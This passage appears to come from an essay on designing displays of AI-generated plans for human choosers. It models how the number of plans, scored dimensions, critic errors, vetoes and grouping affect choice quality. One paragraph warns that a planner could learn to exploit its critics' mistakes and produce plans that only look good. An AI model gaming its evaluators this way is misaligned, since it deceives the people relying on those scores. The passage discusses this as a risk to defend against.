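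Suppose she uses two of four dimensions. Her *r* is 0.71 if the dimensions are unrelated and 0.91 if *c* is 0.5, because the dimensions she reads are then correlated with those she skips. If the dimensions conflict mildly, with *c* at −0.2, her *r* is only 0.50, and twelve plans give her a gain of 0.81, slightly less than she would get from three plans weighed in full.

### What an extra dimension adds

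The same model applies to dimensions of unequal weight. If they are unrelated and she weights those she uses correctly, then

*r* = √(sum of squared weights of the dimensions she uses / sum of squared weights of all dimensions that matter)

The denominator already includes dimensions that matter but are missing from the table, such as a plan's effect on public opinion. Adding a score for one of them therefore lowers *r* only if the new score displaces something more important.

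Suppose five dimensions matter: cost (weight 4), risk (3), speed (2), staffing (1) and publicity (1). At first the table shows all of them except publicity, and the person uses cost and risk. Then the designer adds publicity.

| Dimensions she uses | *r* | Gain with 3 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and risk, as before | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Cost, risk and publicity | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Cost and publicity | 0.74 | 0.63 |
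| Risk and publicity | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Using the minor dimension alongside the others adds almost nothing, but using it instead of cost loses more than a third of the gain. People are most likely to make this substitution when the new information is vivid or easy to judge, as the drone renderings were. They may also make more mistakes adding up scores when the list is longer, as may have happened in Pachur's experiments.

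A missing dimension can also be the most important one. If the table leaves out reversibility, which has a weight of 5, instead of publicity, someone who uses cost and risk has an *r* of only 0.67. Once a critic scores reversibility and she uses it with cost, her *r* rises 28 percent to 0.86. Doubling the number of plans from three to six would raise her gain by 50 percent if *r* stayed the same, but doubling it from 12 to 24 would raise it by only 20 percent. On these assumptions, a designer with a very short list should usually add plans first, while one who already has a dozen should look for an important missing dimension.

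### Where plans differ from apartments

In the model, a plan is a row of numbers, but a real plan may be a document of many pages. An official with an hour can spend twenty minutes on each of three plans or five minutes on each of twelve. Each extra plan leaves less time for the others, while an extra score takes only a moment to read. Her *r* may therefore fall faster with extra plans than experiments with short tables suggest.

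AI-generated plans may also be close copies of one another, particularly if they come from the same system. If a share *q* of the variation in value is common to all the plans in a set, the expected gain from choosing the best one is multiplied by √(1 − *q*). If that share is 73 percent, choosing the best of twelve plans gains no more on average than choosing the best of three independent ones, and the twelve take four times as long to read.

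The scores also contain errors because a plan's risk score, unlike an apartment's rent, is a critic's estimate. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, someone who uses the scores perfectly has an *r* of only 0.71. The plan with the highest score will also disappoint her, because part of its lead probably comes from a lucky error. With three plans, the winner appears to be 1.20 standard deviations better than average but is really 0.60 better. With twelve, it appears to be 2.30 better but is really 1.15 better. The longer list still gives her a better plan, but that plan's score overstates its quality by nearly twice as much.

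This calculation assumes random errors. A planner that learned what the critics reward could produce plans that exploit their mistakes, and a longer list might then contain more plans that only look good. Drexler's requirement that evaluators be diverse and independent matters here. In the example, averaging two critics' scores raises *r* from 0.71 to 0.82 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.73 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

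### Consequences for designers

The suggestions below are inferences from the model and from experiments on other kinds of choice. No experiment has tested them on people choosing among scored AI plans.

The most promising design has software write many plans and show only a few. Suppose software ranks twelve plans with a correlation of 0.6 with their true values and shows the top three, and a person judges those three perfectly. Her expected gain is about 1.4, compared with 0.85 for three plans picked at random. To do as well choosing from all twelve, she would need her own judgments to have a correlation of 0.88 with the true values. The wildfire game supports this approach, as does general guidance such as *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which advises designers to avoid offering too many options, prefer diverse ones and highlight the differences between those that look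 similar.

Software can safely remove dominated plans if the scores are accurate. If the scores are not accurate, it should remove a plan only when the gap is larger than the likely error. Removing dominated plans shortens the list much less when there are many dimensions, because fewer plans are dominated. Crude screening will probably work worse on the remaining plans, since elimination did little better than chance in Johnson and Payne's simulation when no option was dominated. The display should therefore help people weigh these plans, for example by showing what each one gains and loses against the current favourite.

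If a dimension is a true veto, such as a legal limit or a risk that nobody would accept, software can apply it before anyone sees the list. This removes rows from the table, and it can also remove a column if people need to know only that every remaining plan passed. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found that people did better when they had to choose from the software's list than when they could go outside it, but their classifier was more accurate than people working alone (85 percent versus 76 percent). When Cresswell and colleagues' model was poor at recognising a kind of object, people tended to do worse with its lists than without them. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses the danger that someone who would have chosen correctly alone makes a mistake because of the restricted list.

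Vetoes should also be few, because each added cutoff is another chance for a scoring error to reject a good plan. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of one point and a plan's true score is one point above every cutoff. The plan has a 16 percent chance of failing a given cutoff, a 50 percent chance of failing at least one of four, and a 75 percent chance of failing at least one of eight. Software that applies cutoffs should therefore state them, list the plans it rejected and show how narrowly each one failed. The person can then recover a plan that missed a cutoff by a fraction of a point but is otherwise excellent.

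Grouping minor dimensions is probably better than hiding them or giving each its own column. Suppose cost has a weight of 4, risk has 3 and six minor dimensions have 1 each. Someone who uses three columns has an *r* of 0.92 if the third is a single minor dimension, and 1 if it combines all six. A group should not include a dimension that could rule out a plan by itself, because an average can hide one disastrous score. Grouping also helps with overlapping dimensions, such as the two measures of lift in the drone experiment, which people might otherwise count twice.

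Users can help the designer decide which dimensions are minor. In the tool described in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025), users sort their criteria into priority tiers and revise them after reacting to concrete options, some of which a language model creates as difficult test cases. A table could then show the top tier in full and group the rest under headings that users can open.

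The order in which people see information may also matter. Xu and colleagues suggest having designers work with the numbers first and adding renderings later, so that they don't reject a design early because of its appearance. For written plans, this would mean comparing the scores before reading the planners' descriptions, which could make a weak plan sound persuasive. People would still need to read the full text of the finalists, because a plan can fail for a reason that none of the critics scored.
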